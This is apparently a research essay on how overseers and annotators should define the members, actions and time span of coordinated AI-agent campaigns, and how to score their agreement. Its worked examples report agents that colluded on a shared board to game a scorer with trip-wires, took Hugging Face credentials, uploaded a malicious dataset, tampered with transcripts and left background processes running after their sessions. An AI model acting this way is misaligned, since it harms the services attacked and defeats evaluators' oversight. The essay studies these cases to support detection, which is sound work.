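Anthropic relied on other signs, including IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and closely matched timing. Many of the prompts looked harmless individually, but they became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

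This evidence can point to agents outside the campaign. The companies bought access through proxy services, which resell it using large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The same operator controlled all the accounts, but only some of the requests belonged to a campaign. If common control were enough for membership, every agent OpenAI launched in July would also be a member, including the many that never reached the board.

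Requiring common control also excludes willing partners. If agents from two developers met on a public wiki and agreed to attack a website together, an annotator using this criterion would have to record two campaigns or leave out one developer's agents.

A campaign's boundary can also depend on who controls the agents. Anthropic says the three campaigns used similar methods, but it separates them because it traced them to three companies. The smallest, DeepSeek's, involved over 150,000 exchanges and the largest, MiniMax's, over 13 million, so if all three were labelled as one campaign, most of its exchanges would be MiniMax's. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders can't easily check whether a particular account is in the right campaign because Anthropic holds the records behind the attribution.

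### Brief members, objectors and agents with two roles

The table below applies the first three criteria to six kinds of agent that annotators are likely to disagree about. It leaves out common control because any of the six could have the same operator as the rest of the campaign, or a different one.

| Agent | Exchanged messages? | Shared the aim? | Contributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reads the board | No | Perhaps | Only if it acts on what it read |
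| Copies a tactic without contact | No | Has the same aim separately | Usually not |
| Helps unknowingly | Often | No | Yes |
| Joins briefly | Yes | Yes, for a time | Anything from nothing to a great deal |
| Vetoes a step but stays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serves two efforts | Yes, in both | Yes, in both | Yes, in both |

None of the criteria sets a minimum duration, so an annotator who wants to exclude agents that took part only briefly has to add one. Duration is a poor test, because an agent that finds a working credential and stops running five minutes later has contributed more to an attack than one that spends a day on fruitless searches. It makes more sense to judge membership by what the agent did, and to record separately when it joined and left.

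The agents on the July board developed a custom of posting vetoes. One agent, 38148C, vetoed a plan for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. A LessWrong commenter thanked it for this, but noted that the same agent had found the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded the malicious dataset. The agent was clearly a member of the campaign, since it helped the attack in other ways and used the group's own procedure to object to this one method.

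Vaid's honest agents contrast with 38148C. When one of them posted a warning in the team chat, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. Like 38148C, that agent was in contact with the group and objected in writing. But it did nothing to help the cheating and made it less common, so it should not count as a member.

An agent can also belong to two efforts at once. Some agents in July formed what they called "exact task teams" with others that had received the same task, and an agent could work with its team while taking part in the attack. All of the criteria allow this overlap, but a partition does not because it puts each agent in only one group.

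### Coordination as a matter of degree

Researchers who study social media have tried to avoid a yes-or-no decision. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, collected about 11 million tweets from the month before the vote. For the 1% of users who retweeted most (10,782 accounts), they measured how similar each pair's retweets were. Obscure tweets counted for more, because two people are less likely to both retweet one by chance.

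A statistical filter then removed links that carried little information, leaving 276,775. Nizzoli and colleagues raised the threshold in small steps instead of choosing one cut-off. At each step they dropped the weaker links, removed users with no links left, and sorted the remaining users into communities again. A user's degree of coordination depends on how high the threshold rises before that user is removed. At a threshold of 0.9, only the strongest 10% of links remain.

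Campaigners against a tax measure called the loan charge kept most of their members up to a threshold of about 0.9, while a group that attacked Labour over antisemitism did so only up to about 0.55. A single threshold of 0.7 would keep most of the first group and break up much of the second, though both were more tightly connected than the supporters of the main parties.

The scale used to score similarity matters as much as the cut-off. When Nizzoli and colleagues applied a cut-off of 0.9 to the raw similarity scores, as earlier researchers had done, only six links remained, which can connect at most 12 accounts. On their own scale, the same cut-off keeps roughly 27,700 links. Lowering the raw cut-off also enlarged the Conservative group much more than the Labour one.

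In the invented example of twenty agents, a score of this kind could explain the boundary dispute. Suppose agents 1 to 6 score 0.9, agents 7 to 10 score 0.6 and the rest score 0.2. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 gives Annotator A's campaign, and any threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 gives Annotator B's. The annotators could agree on every agent's score and still report different members.

Scores keep information that a yes-or-no label loses, but someone still has to choose a threshold before stopping or investigating particular agents. The score must also measure the right thing. Nizzoli and colleagues define coordination as a remarkable or suspicious similarity between users, which doesn't require contact. By that standard, Vaid's 133 first-round cheaters might look highly coordinated.

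Similarity also can't show whether a group is deceptive. Meta's rules, as quoted in *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023), cover accounts that work together inauthentically, with fake accounts central to the operation. Nizzoli and colleagues treat coordination and inauthenticity as separate, since activists often coordinate openly under their own names, and a single fake account can mislead people on its own.

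### How threat analysts keep clusters apart

Analysts who track hackers have been drawing these boundaries for longer, and they use more than one kind of group. The standards body OASIS (2025) maintains STIX, a common format for sharing information about cyber threats. In STIX, a campaign is a set of attacks over a period against specific targets, usually with a well-defined objective. An intrusion set is a wider collection of behaviour and resources that analysts believe a single organisation directs, and it can include many campaigns over many years. The definition of a campaign resembles the shared-aim criterion, and that of an intrusion set resembles common control.

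STIX also lets analysts add new activity to an intrusion set without knowing who is behind it, and the people behind one set may support others. For an investigation in progress, analysts can use a looser object called a grouping, whose contents need only share a context. An analyst could put the German wiki and the Hugging Face attack in one grouping without claiming they were a single campaign.

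The term "intrusion set" fits AI agents less naturally because it refers to activity with a single organisation behind it. OpenAI launched the July agents but did not direct the attack, and the agents that directed it were not an organisation in the usual sense. An analyst would have to decide which of these to count as the organisation.

The committee that developed STIX also discussed how much evidence should connect an incident to a campaign. *Definitions for Campaigns, Intrusion Sets and Threat Actors* (Keirstead, 2016) replies to draft definitions from another participant, Gary Katz. Katz said some security teams added an incident to a campaign if it shared features from at least two stages of the attack with earlier incidents, provided those features were fairly unusual and hard to change. The "zz" prefix that appeared both on the wiki and in July would fail this test, because any agent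 can easily change a prefix. Keirstead asked whether a campaign should group only intrusion sets and the people behind attacks, and never techniques on their own. If so, copying a technique would not be enough to make an agent a member.

Analysts can keep two sets of activity separate until they have enough evidence to join them. Berninger (2019), in *Going ATOMIC*, explains how the security company FireEye did this. It had about 50 named groups of attackers and thousands of smaller "uncategorized" clusters of directly linked activity. Analysts merged a cluster into another group once they could prove a connection, or gave it its own name once they understood it well enough.

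To find clusters that should probably be merged, FireEye compared their malware, infrastructure and methods, giving more weight to rare features. It needed examples to decide how much each kind of evidence should count, but analysts had examined only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. The company therefore made artificial clusters by sampling from its established groups, and counted two samples as a match only if they came from the same group. This tests whether a model can reunite pieces of groups that analysts have already agreed on, but not whether the analysts drew those groups correctly, so it offers little help with a disputed boundary.

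Mandiant, a security company now owned by Google, warns that if analysts require too much evidence before merging clusters, defenders will struggle to deal with important threats in time. One compromise is to publish each link with a level of confidence. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* marks activity as confirmed, suspected or possibly associated with a known group. Labellers could do the same for agents 7 to 10, but the grade would only show how sure an analyst is of a connection. Labellers would still have to decide whether that kind of connection makes an agent a member.

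### One definition or several

A single fixed definition of a campaign makes detectors' scores comparable across research groups and makes it harder to choose a convenient boundary after the event. A developer whose agents have caused harm may prefer a definition that counts fewer agents as participants, and a company selling a detector may prefer whichever definition gives it the best score.

The reply is that people use campaign labels for different purposes, and no single membership list suits them all. Even STIX, a fixed standard, has separate objects for a set of attacks and for the organisation behind them. If a rule is broad enough to include everyone who might continue an attack, it would be unfair to use it to list those responsible for the attack.

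The main argument for letting the definition depend on the overseer's purpose is that different purposes require different lists of agents. Someone trying to stop an attack in progress should include silent readers who have the stolen credentials, because they could continue the attack after the others have gone. Someone deciding which agents knowingly broke the rules should leave out unknowing helpers. Someone studying how a tactic spreads needs to know about agents that copied it without joining anything. In the invented example, B's list of ten might be right for the first purpose and A's list of six for the second.

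The objection to letting the purpose of the labelling set a campaign's boundary is that annotators can easily leave that purpose unstated. Two annotators with different purposes will then appear to disagree about the facts, and a researcher who reuses their labels may not realise that they were answering different questions. This approach also restores some of the freedom to choose a convenient boundary.

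It still seems better to let the definition depend on purpose, as long as the overseer states the purpose and fixes the criterion before anyone reads the logs. Annotators with the same purpose then apply the same rule, and nobody can change it after learning which agents it includes. If A and B still disagreed about agents 7 to 10, it would be about what the agents did or how the rule applied to them.

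## Which actions and what time span belong to a campaign

Annotators who agree on a campaign's members can still disagree about which of those members' actions belong to it and what period it covers. An agent may work for hours on its own task before it meets the others, return to that task between joint projects, and leave behind scripts that keep posting messages after it has finished.

### Which of a member's actions count

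Even when all annotators agree that an agent belongs to a campaign, they may disagree about four kinds of entry in its log: preparation, work on its assigned task, upkeep of shared tools, and effects that continue after the agent stops. The July attack on Hugging Face has examples of each.

According to METR, at about 08:00 on 9 July the agent that founded the main board found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might be useful. It then asked the board whether anyone had credentials. Its browsing served only its own task, while the request led other agents to look for a way in. A rule based on purpose would therefore count only the request as preparation for the attack. A rule based on effect would also count the browsing, along with the agent's first experiments with Artifactory, because the board would not have existed without them. Such a rule needs some other limit, or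 almost everything the agent did becomes preparation.

An agent's work on its assigned task can also help the group. An agent called V8SAME was assigned to get the flag, the piece of data that proves an exploit has worked. It extracted the flag from its target, compared it with one that agents on the board had worked out by reverse engineering, and reported that the two matched. The comparison helped every agent that wanted to cheat.

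The same kind of action can belong to a campaign in one log and not in another. Some of the July agents wanted to study the scorer, which ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. They set up trip-wires, scripts that would post to the board when the scorer read the flag file. Others persuaded one agent, EARLY[big], to submit while it still had a large budget left so that it could run such an experiment. Submitting is normally the last step of an agent's own task, but EARLY[big] also did it for the group, a difference that an annotator who labels by type of action would miss.

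Upkeep is harder to assign to one campaign because several projects can depend on the same tool. The agents ran in isolated environments called containers, which sometimes crashed and reset. An agent called NEWSIG built a system that posted regular signals to the board, so the others could tell that a reset had happened when the signals stopped. METR identified 1,547 automated messages that tracked resets. These messages belong to the wider effort to cheat the scorer, since that effort used the reset information in several ways, but they belong to the attack on Hugging Face only if the attackers relied on them.

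METR also found messages that were posted after their writers' transcripts had ended. In its last tracing test, three of the 100 randomly chosen messages appeared 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after the end. The third came from a background process that wrote to the board whenever the file-bundling program tar ran. METR found the command that had launched this process many hours before the message appeared.

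An annotator could call the message the agent's action, since the agent had chosen what would trigger it. But the agent made no decision when the message was sent and may no longer have been running. METR thinks the agent was probably still running, because its container was still active, and that the end of the transcript is missing. Alternatively, the container may have outlasted the agent. The annotator can avoid the question by recording the launch as an action and the message as its effect, each with its own time. Recording only the message would extend the agent's participation by three and a half hours without any evidence of what the agent was doing.

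It can even be hard to tell whether an effect was intended or accidental. METR found 351 messages that looked like trip-wire output, but it expects most to be false positives, because agents often set off their own scripts and the resulting messages look the same.

Other actions are missing from the log of the agent that performed them. A reset erased recent entries from an agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state, but left its messages on the board. An agent that sent two of the 100 messages later noticed posts of its own that it did not remember sending. Such posts are still the agent's actions, but an annotator who reads only transcripts will not find them.

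### When a campaign starts and ends

Annotators can choose between at least two starting points and two end points, which in the July attack were days apart.

| Point | Definition | In the attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | One future member reads or answers another's message | Late on 8 July, on the main board |
| First joint act | A member acts on another's request or discovery in pursuit of the shared aim | 9 July, when agents took up the search for credentials |
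| Last joint act | The last action of that kind | 13 July, when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents |
| Last effect | The last consequence of the members' actions | Unknown, since agents had posted private Hugging Face data to the board |

Someone who wants to catch the next campaign early would start the time span at first contact, while someone assessing the damage needs it to run until the last effect, which can come long after every member has stopped acting.

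Neither starting point shows when the attack became large. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed, early on 11 July, that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. The share then rose quickly to over 90%. An annotator who sees the attack as a mass effort could reasonably date its start to that point, nearly two days after the first search for credentials.

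The end is hard to date for a different reason. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. The attack then dwindled until Hugging Face cut off access the next day. Either date could serve as the end, though the agents didn't decide they had finished on either one.

### How a pause can split a campaign

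Suppose the same agents work together from 10:00 to 12:00, do nothing for six hours, and work together again from 18:00 to 20:00. An annotator who allows gaps of up to eight hours would record one campaign, and an annotator who allows only four would record two.

To decide whether two periods of activity belong to one campaign, it helps to ask what carried over from the first to the second. On the morning of 9 July, a first wave of agents tried trip-wires, but the attempts then largely stopped. The organiser PHASEONE[big] later read the early reports and assigned new agents to continue. Early on 11 July, one of their trip-wires sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Because the second wave built on the first, one campaign is the better label despite the pause and the change of agents.

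Without other evidence of contact between the June and July agents, an annotator should record their boards as two campaigns. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory that held none of the June messages, so the new set of agents that had begun writing to each other by 17:00 on 8 July had no earlier messages to read. The boards are not one campaign merely because both fall within the dates OpenAI set for METR's investigation.

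Detectors require a similar choice about how close together in time two actions must be to count as coordinated. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested seven time windows, from ten seconds to one day, on 14 datasets of known information operations on social media. They linked accounts that reposted the same post within the window. Short windows picked out tightly synchronised accounts but could miss slower coordination. Long windows caught slower groups but could also link people who had independently shared a popular post.

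Fixed windows can separate actions that are close together in time. With hourly windows, reposts at 10:59 and 11:01 fall in different windows and create no link. Overlapping windows are meant to solve this, but Panayiotou and colleagues found that they had a negligible effect on precision and recall. Perhaps coordinated accounts share enough posts that losing one link rarely separates them. The length of the window mattered much more. Choosing it requires a judgement about how slowly people or agents can act and still be acting together.

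### Measuring agreement on time spans

Kappa requires a fixed list of items that both annotators label. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rules it out for span annotation because annotators can mark different numbers of spans in different places.

A simple alternative is intersection over union, also called Jaccard similarity, which divides the time both annotators include by the time at least one of them includes. Suppose that in the invented example Annotator A dates the campaign from 10:00 to 14:00 and Annotator B from 12:00 to 16:00. They share two hours (12:00 to 14:00) and together cover six (10:00 to 16:00), so their score is 2/6, or 0.33.

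Researchers often turn this into a yes-or-no match by setting a threshold, such as 0.5. A and B fall below that, so they would get no more credit than if they had dated the campaign to different weeks. To reach 0.5, two four-hour spans must share at least 2 hours 40 minutes.

A threshold can also produce inconsistent matches. Imagine three annotators who all end the Hugging Face attack at 01:30 on 12 July:

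- The first starts it with the request for credentials at 08:00 on 9 July, which gives 65.5 hours.
- The second starts it when an agent found working credentials, at about 09:40 on 10 July, which gives 39.8 hours.
- The third starts it with the first successful malicious upload, at about 04:40 on 11 July, which gives 20.8 hours.

The second annotator's label matches the first (0.61) and the third (0.52), but the first and third labels do not match (0.32). An evaluator who merged matching labels would group all three, even though the first and third fail the test when compared with each other.

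Annotators can also disagree about whether a pause ends a campaign. If one annotator marks a single campaign from 10:00 to 20:00 and another marks two, from 10:00 to 12:00 and from 18:00 to 20:00, each short span covers only 2 of the long span's 10 hours. Each therefore scores 2/10 and neither counts as a match, even if the annotators agree exactly about when the agents were active. It is better to have annotators mark periods of activity first and then group them into campaigns.

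Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing covers the whole record, including the time that neither annotator marked. Like other forms of alpha, it equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. The unitizing version uses the lengths over which the annotators' spans and gaps intersect. Cutting the log into one-hour slots gives a simplified version of the calculation.

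In a 24-hour log, A and B disagree about 4 hours, so Dₒ is 4/24, or 0.167. They assign 48 hourly labels, of which 8 are "in the campaign" and 40 are "outside it". Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random would differ, which is 2 × 8 × 40 / (48 × 47), or 0.284. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.167/0.284, or 0.41. If the log ran only from 09:00 to 17:00, Dₒ would be 0.5, Dₑ would be 0.533, and alpha would fall to 0.06. The annotators marked the same spans both times, but the shorter log has fewer hours that both labelled "outside it". Anyone reporting alpha should therefore say how much of the log it covers.

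Gamma, which Mathet and co-authors introduced in 2015, first works out which of one annotator's spans corresponds to which of the other's. *Seshat* (2020), a tool for managing the annotation of audio recordings, calculates it in three steps:

1. Pair the spans so that the total cost is as low as possible. A pair costs more the further apart its start and end points are, relative to the lengths of the spans. A span left without a partner has a fixed cost.
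2. Calculate the disorder of this pairing, δ, which is its average cost.
3. Compare it with the disorder expected by chance, δₑ, to get γ = 1 − δ/δₑ.

In the usual formula, the dissimilarity of a pair is the distance between the starts plus the distance between the ends, divided by the combined length of the spans, all squared. For A and B this is ((2 + 2)/(4 + 4))², or 0.25. Leaving the spans unpaired would add 1 for each, so gamma pairs them. If chance placement gave a disorder of 0.75, gamma would be 1 − 0.25/0.75, or 0.67. A and B get partial credit, but would get none under a threshold of 0.5.

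Gamma can be too lenient with spans that don't overlap. If one annotator marks 10:00 to 14:00 and another marks 14:00 to 18:00, the penalty is 1 for pairing the spans and 2 for leaving them unpaired, so gamma treats them as one campaign whose times an annotator got wrong. Gamma is also undefined when one annotator marks nothing. *LLMs as Span Annotators* leaves these cases out of gamma and uses a separate score for them, which is 1 when neither annotator marks anything and falls as one of them marks more. Without such a score, the results would omit every log on which annotators disagreed about whether there was a campaign.

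*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes boundary edit distance as often the more robust choice when annotators divide logs into consecutive phases. Boundary edit distance counts the fewest changes needed to turn one annotator's boundaries into the other's, and it allows for near misses. It suits a campaign split into planning, attack and clean-up better than a single campaign with quiet time on either side.

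### What agent logs show about agreement

Researchers have measured agreement on spans within a single agent's log. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mark the steps where agents went wrong in 1,821 recorded episodes. The episodes came from six tasks, including text games and travel planning. Two spans counted as a match if their intersection over union was at least 0.5.

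Agreement on location, measured by F1, ranged from 0.506 for simulated science experiments to 0.732 for household tasks. F1 here is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of spans the two models marked. If both models marked the same number of spans, an F1 of 0.506 means about half of each model's spans had no match in the other's.

Shopping and travel-planning episodes both averaged about six steps, but agreement was 0.714 for shopping and 0.533 for travel planning, so log length does not explain the range in agreement.

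Agreement on campaigns would probably be lower, because Huang and colleagues made the task easier. They counted only failures that both models had labelled as core, which meant those that made the episode fail or prevented a significant gain in score. Both models also received a draft annotation from rule-based software, which may have made their answers more similar. The labelling scheme also defined where each type of failure began and ended. In the text games, for example, a loop started at the first repeated action, while a failure to try an available exit started when the agent first passed the exit and lasted until the episode ended. Nobody has published comparable rules for where a campaign starts and stops.

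Gao and colleagues measured agreement on what an agent was doing in a given passage, using three levels of detail.

| Level | Categories | Kappa, two people | Kappa, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 10 | 0.814 | 0.759 |
| Sub-action | 46 | 0.436 | 0.711 |
| Most specific | 120 | 0.268 | 0.653 |

Agreement between people fell sharply as the categories became narrower, while agreement between models fell only a little. The models weren't necessarily better annotators, since kappa at the most specific level was only 0.27 to 0.33 when Gao and colleagues compared each model with a person on 36 passages. Shared habits may explain the difference, as with the two models that coded Lütje's sentences. The samples also differed, with 90 passages for the two people and 523 for the three models.

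The kappa values cover only the 523 passages that all three models had marked, so they don't measure disagreement about where a behaviour occurred. Someone annotating a campaign has to get both the location and the category right. Annotators are likely to agree much more on broad labels such as "planning" than on narrow ones such as "maintaining a tool for the attack", but the narrow label often determines whether an action belongs to the campaign.

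### Separating disputes from clock errors

Some differences in dating come from missing timestamps rather than judgement. METR's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by running a command that displays the date, and assumed the actions between those moments were evenly spaced.

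To test this, METR hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The test mostly covered stretches with many known times, and METR warns that it does not effectively measure errors near the start or end of a log, where annotators often need to look to determine when an agent joined or left.

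A clock error reduces agreement more when the span is short. If two annotators mark the same four-hour period but one works from a clock that is 12 seconds slow, their intersection over union is 0.998. For a five-minute burst, like the shortest windows in MoltGraph, a 12-second error gives 0.92 and a two-minute error gives 0.43, which is below a threshold of 0.5. A nine-hour error would leave the four-hour spans with no overlap.

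These disagreements arise only when annotators use different clocks. If both rely on the same reconstructed times, an error shifts both labels equally, so they still agree, though both may be wrong. In METR's data, one agent seemed to have tampered with its transcript before the main board existed. METR now thinks this apparent order is a mistake, caused by a misordered transcript, a bad time estimate or a misreading of what the agent did. Two annotators who accepted the date would agree that the tampering project began before its members had met.

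Evaluators can check whether clock error explains a disagreement by shifting each boundary by the largest plausible error and recalculating agreement. If the annotators still differ by hours, they probably disagree about what counts as the start or end of the campaign.

### When the membership changes

A campaign can outlast all of its original members. The attack's eleven chief coordinators had all stopped by early 12 July. On 13 July an agent called CDA23 was coordinating work on the board. METR believes, with less confidence, that this work included what remained of the attack. A single list of members for the whole period would include CDA23 and the eleven without showing that they led at different times.

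Campaigns on social media vary in the same way. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, contrasts spammers that repeat a fixed pattern with state-sponsored operations that can run for years and change the kinds of accounts they use. *Temporal dynamics of coordinated online behavior* (Tardelli and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the stability of coordinated groups.

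Giving each member its own start and end times records these changes and shows how disputes about members and times combine. In the invented example, A includes six agents for four hours, or 24 agent-hours, and B includes ten agents for four hours, or 40 agent-hours. They overlap only on agents 1 to 6 from 12:00 to 14:00, which is 12 of the 52 agent-hours that at least one of them includes. Their agreement is 0.60 on members alone, 0.33 on time alone, and 0.23 on both together. An evaluator could count actions instead of hours, which would give busy agents more weight.

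A dispute about when a campaign ended may also cause the dispute about which agents belonged to it. If agents 7 to 10 arrived after 14:00, A would leave them out because the campaign A labelled had already ended. Asking A to reconsider their membership would achieve little until A and B agreed on an end time.

Labels without dates can make a detector look worse than it is. For each time window, Panayiotou and colleagues calculated recall as the share of all the campaign's labelled accounts that the detector placed in a group. If a campaign had 100 labelled accounts and only 20 were active in a one-hour window, a detector that found all 20 would have a recall of 20%. Low recall with short windows may therefore partly reflect how few accounts were active in each window.

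## How the adjusted Rand index and B-cubed score a boundary dispute

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) and B-cubed each reduce a disagreement about membership to one number by comparing which agents each annotator grouped together. Neither uses dates or actions. In the invented example, A's campaign is agents 1 to 6 and B's is agents 1 to 10. Under the singleton encoding, which puts each agent outside the campaign in a group of one, the ARI is 0.43 and the B-cubed score is 0.82. The same disagreement might therefore look large from the ARI alone and small from the B-cubed score alone.

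### The adjusted Rand index

The ARI counts pairs of agents. Twenty agents form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and each annotator either places the two agents of a pair in the same group or keeps them apart. The counting starts from a contingency table, which has a row for each of A's groups, a column for each of B's, and in each cell the number of agents that the two groups share. The full table here has 15 rows and 11 columns, but most rows and columns are alike:

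| | B's campaign (1–10) | B's ten groups of one | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's campaign (1–6) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A's groups of one, agents 7–10 | 1 in each row | 0 | 1 each |
| A's groups of one, agents 11–20 | 0 | 1 in each row | 1 each |

A group of *k* agents contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so A's campaign of six has 15 pairs and B's campaign of ten has 45. Only the cell with six agents has more than one, so both annotators group the same 15 pairs together. B alone groups another 30 pairs, A alone groups none, and both keep the remaining 145 apart.

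The original Rand index, from 1971, is the share of pairs on which the annotators agree. Here it is (15 + 145)/190, or 0.84. Most of that comes from the 145 pairs that both annotators keep apart, and these pairs are weak evidence that the annotators saw the same campaign. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022) explain in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices* that such pairs usually outnumber the others by so much that the Rand index tends to fall between 0.7 and 1, however well or badly the groupings match.

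Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie published the standard correction in 1985. It asks how many pairs the annotators would share if both kept their group sizes but filled the groups at random. B's campaign has 45 pairs, and each has a 15 in 190 chance of also falling in A's campaign, so the expected number is 45 × 15/190, or 3.55. The ARI is then

ARI = (shared pairs − expected pairs) / (mean of the two pair counts − expected pairs)

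The mean of 15 and 45 is 30, so the ARI is (15 − 3.55)/(30 − 3.55), or 0.43. Identical partitions score 1 because the number of shared pairs then equals both annotators' counts, and therefore their mean. Random groups of the same sizes score 0 on average. A negative score means less agreement than that, which *Adjusted Concordance Index* (Amodio, d'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2015) calls "possible but not interesting".

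An ARI of 0.43 is also the highest that a campaign of six could reach against a campaign of ten in this population. All six of A's agents are already in B's campaign, so the annotators can't share more than 15 pairs. The whole shortfall from 1 therefore comes from the difference in size. If the two campaigns had no agents in common, the ARI would be −0.13.

The ARI of 0.43 doesn't show that the disagreement runs in only one direction. Warrens and van der Hoef split the ARI into two parts, one for each annotator's pairs. B joins every pair that A joins, which gives 1.00 after the chance correction. A joins only 15 of B's 45 pairs, which gives 0.28. The ARI is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower number. Reporting both parts would show that one campaign lies inside the other.

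### B-cubed

*Entity-Based Cross-Document Coreferencing Using the Vector Space Model* (Bagga and Baldwin, 1998) introduced B-cubed to score how well systems sort news articles by the person they mention. Its test set had 197 New York Times articles about 35 people or characters called John Smith, 24 of whom appeared in only one article. The usual scorer at the time, which counted links between articles, gave a precision of 83% to an answer that treated every John Smith as the same man, while B-cubed gave it 23%.

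B-cubed models a reader who finds one article about the right John Smith and then opens everything else in its group. Precision is the share of the group that is about him, and recall is the share of all articles about him that the group contains. B-cubed calculates both for each article, then averages each score across all articles. For agents, the equivalent is an investigator who starts from one suspicious agent and looks up the rest of its group.

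B-cubed needs one partition to serve as the reference and the other as the answer. With A's labels as the reference and B's as the answer, the calculation is:

| Agents | Size of B's group | Agents in it that A also groups together | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 7–10 | 10 | 1 (the agent itself) | 0.1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| 11–20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average precision is (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 + 10 × 1)/20, or 0.70, and the average recall is 1. Evaluators usually combine them as F, their harmonic mean, which here is 2 × 0.70 × 1/(0.70 + 1), or 0.82.

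With B's labels as the reference, precision becomes 1 and recall 0.70, while F stays at 0.82.

An evaluator who looked at the agent-by-agent scores would find the dispute immediately, because agents 7 to 10 each have a precision of 0.1. *Pointwise Metrics for Clustering Evaluation* (2024) takes a similar approach, with scores an evaluator can calculate for one item, one group or any chosen slice of the data.

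B-cubed can give equal weight to every group instead of every agent. Baldwin, Morton and colleagues also describe this version in *Description of the UPenn CAMP System as Used for Coreference* and recommend it for search results. In the invented example, it raises F from 0.82 to 0.97, because B's disputed campaign becomes one group among eleven and the other ten are perfect. It would be a poor choice for labels in which most groups are single uninvolved agents.

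### Why one score is nearly twice the other

Most of the gap between the ARI of 0.43 and the B-cubed F of 0.82 comes from the ARI's chance correction, which B-cubed lacks. If B had picked ten agents at random, F would have averaged 0.68 against A's labels, while the ARI would have averaged 0. Rescaling F so that this random average becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1 gives (0.82 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.45. The two measures are therefore much closer on this dispute than their raw values are.

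The ARI and B-cubed also weight groups differently, and correcting for chance doesn't remove that difference. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of a group's size, so doubling a campaign's size gives it about four times the influence on the ARI. Warrens and van der Hoef give an example with 336 proteins, where the largest class has 43% of the proteins but 67% of the pairs. In an artificial example with two groups of 20 and two of 8, they found an ARI of 0.90 when the partitions matched on the large groups and scrambled the small ones, and 0.36 in the reverse case.

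B-cubed also depends on pairs, but it divides by group size. In an answer group of *k* agents, each wrongly joined pair lowers the precision of each of its two agents by 1/*k*. B's 30 extra pairs are in a group of ten, so they remove 30 × 2/10 = 6 points out of a possible 20, which lowers the average precision to 0.70. The same 30 pairs in a larger group would have reduced it less.

Suppose the reference labels for 20 agents contain a campaign of twelve, a campaign of four and four uninvolved agents. One answer leaves a single agent out of the large campaign, and another misses the small campaign completely:

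| Answer | Pairs missed | ARI | B-cubed F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves one agent out of the campaign of twelve | 11 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Treats the campaign of four as uninvolved agents | 6 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The answer that misses the small campaign entirely scores higher on the ARI than the answer that finds both campaigns but omits one agent from the large one, because the missing agent belonged to eleven pairs and the small campaign contained only six. B-cubed ranks the two answers in the opposite order. Most overseers would probably prefer the B-cubed ranking, since a missed campaign may go uninvestigated, whereas anyone who investigates the large campaign has a chance of finding its twelfth member.

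B-cubed also penalises errors in large groups more than errors in small ones, but less steeply than the ARI. Bagga and Baldwin give an example with twelve items in groups of five, five and two. Joining the group of two to a group of five reduces precision to 76%, and joining the two groups of five reduces it to 58%. The F score is 0.86 for the first error and 0.74 for the second. The ARI drops further, from 0.69 to 0.34, because the first error creates 10 wrong pairs and the second creates 25.

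### One campaign or two

Annotators can also agree on which agents took part but disagree about how many campaigns there were. Suppose both accept agents 1 to 10, but one records a single campaign and the other records two, with agents 1 to 5 in the first and agents 6 to 10 in the second.

Of 20 agents, one annotator puts ten in a single campaign and the other splits those ten into two campaigns of five. The single campaign contains 45 pairs of agents, and the two smaller ones contain 10 each, or 20 in total. Both annotators group all 20 of those pairs together. With 190 pairs among all the agents, the number expected by chance is 45 × 20/190, or 4.74. The adjusted Rand index uses the mean of 45 and 20, which is 32.5, as its maximum, so the score is (20 − 4.74)/(32.5 − 4.74), or 0.55. For B-cubed, with the two campaigns as the reference, each of the ten campaign members has a precision of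 5/10, and each uninvolved agent, counted as its own cluster, has a precision of 1. Average precision is 0.75 and recall is 1, which gives an F-score of 0.86.

| Dispute | Pairs in dispute | ARI | B-cubed F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six members or ten | 30 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| One campaign of ten or two of five | 25 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

Both measures score the second dispute as milder, but that isn't obviously the right ranking for an overseer. If the overseer wants to know which agents to stop, the second dispute doesn't matter, because the annotators list the same ten agents. The first matters a great deal, because it leaves open whether to stop four agents. If the overseer wants to know whether two incidents had a common origin, as with the German wiki and the attack on Hugging Face, the second dispute matters more.

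The scores also don't show which kind of dispute produced them. An evaluator who saw only an ARI of 0.55 couldn't tell whether any agent's membership was in doubt, but could find out by comparing the two lists of members.

### Which errors cost the most

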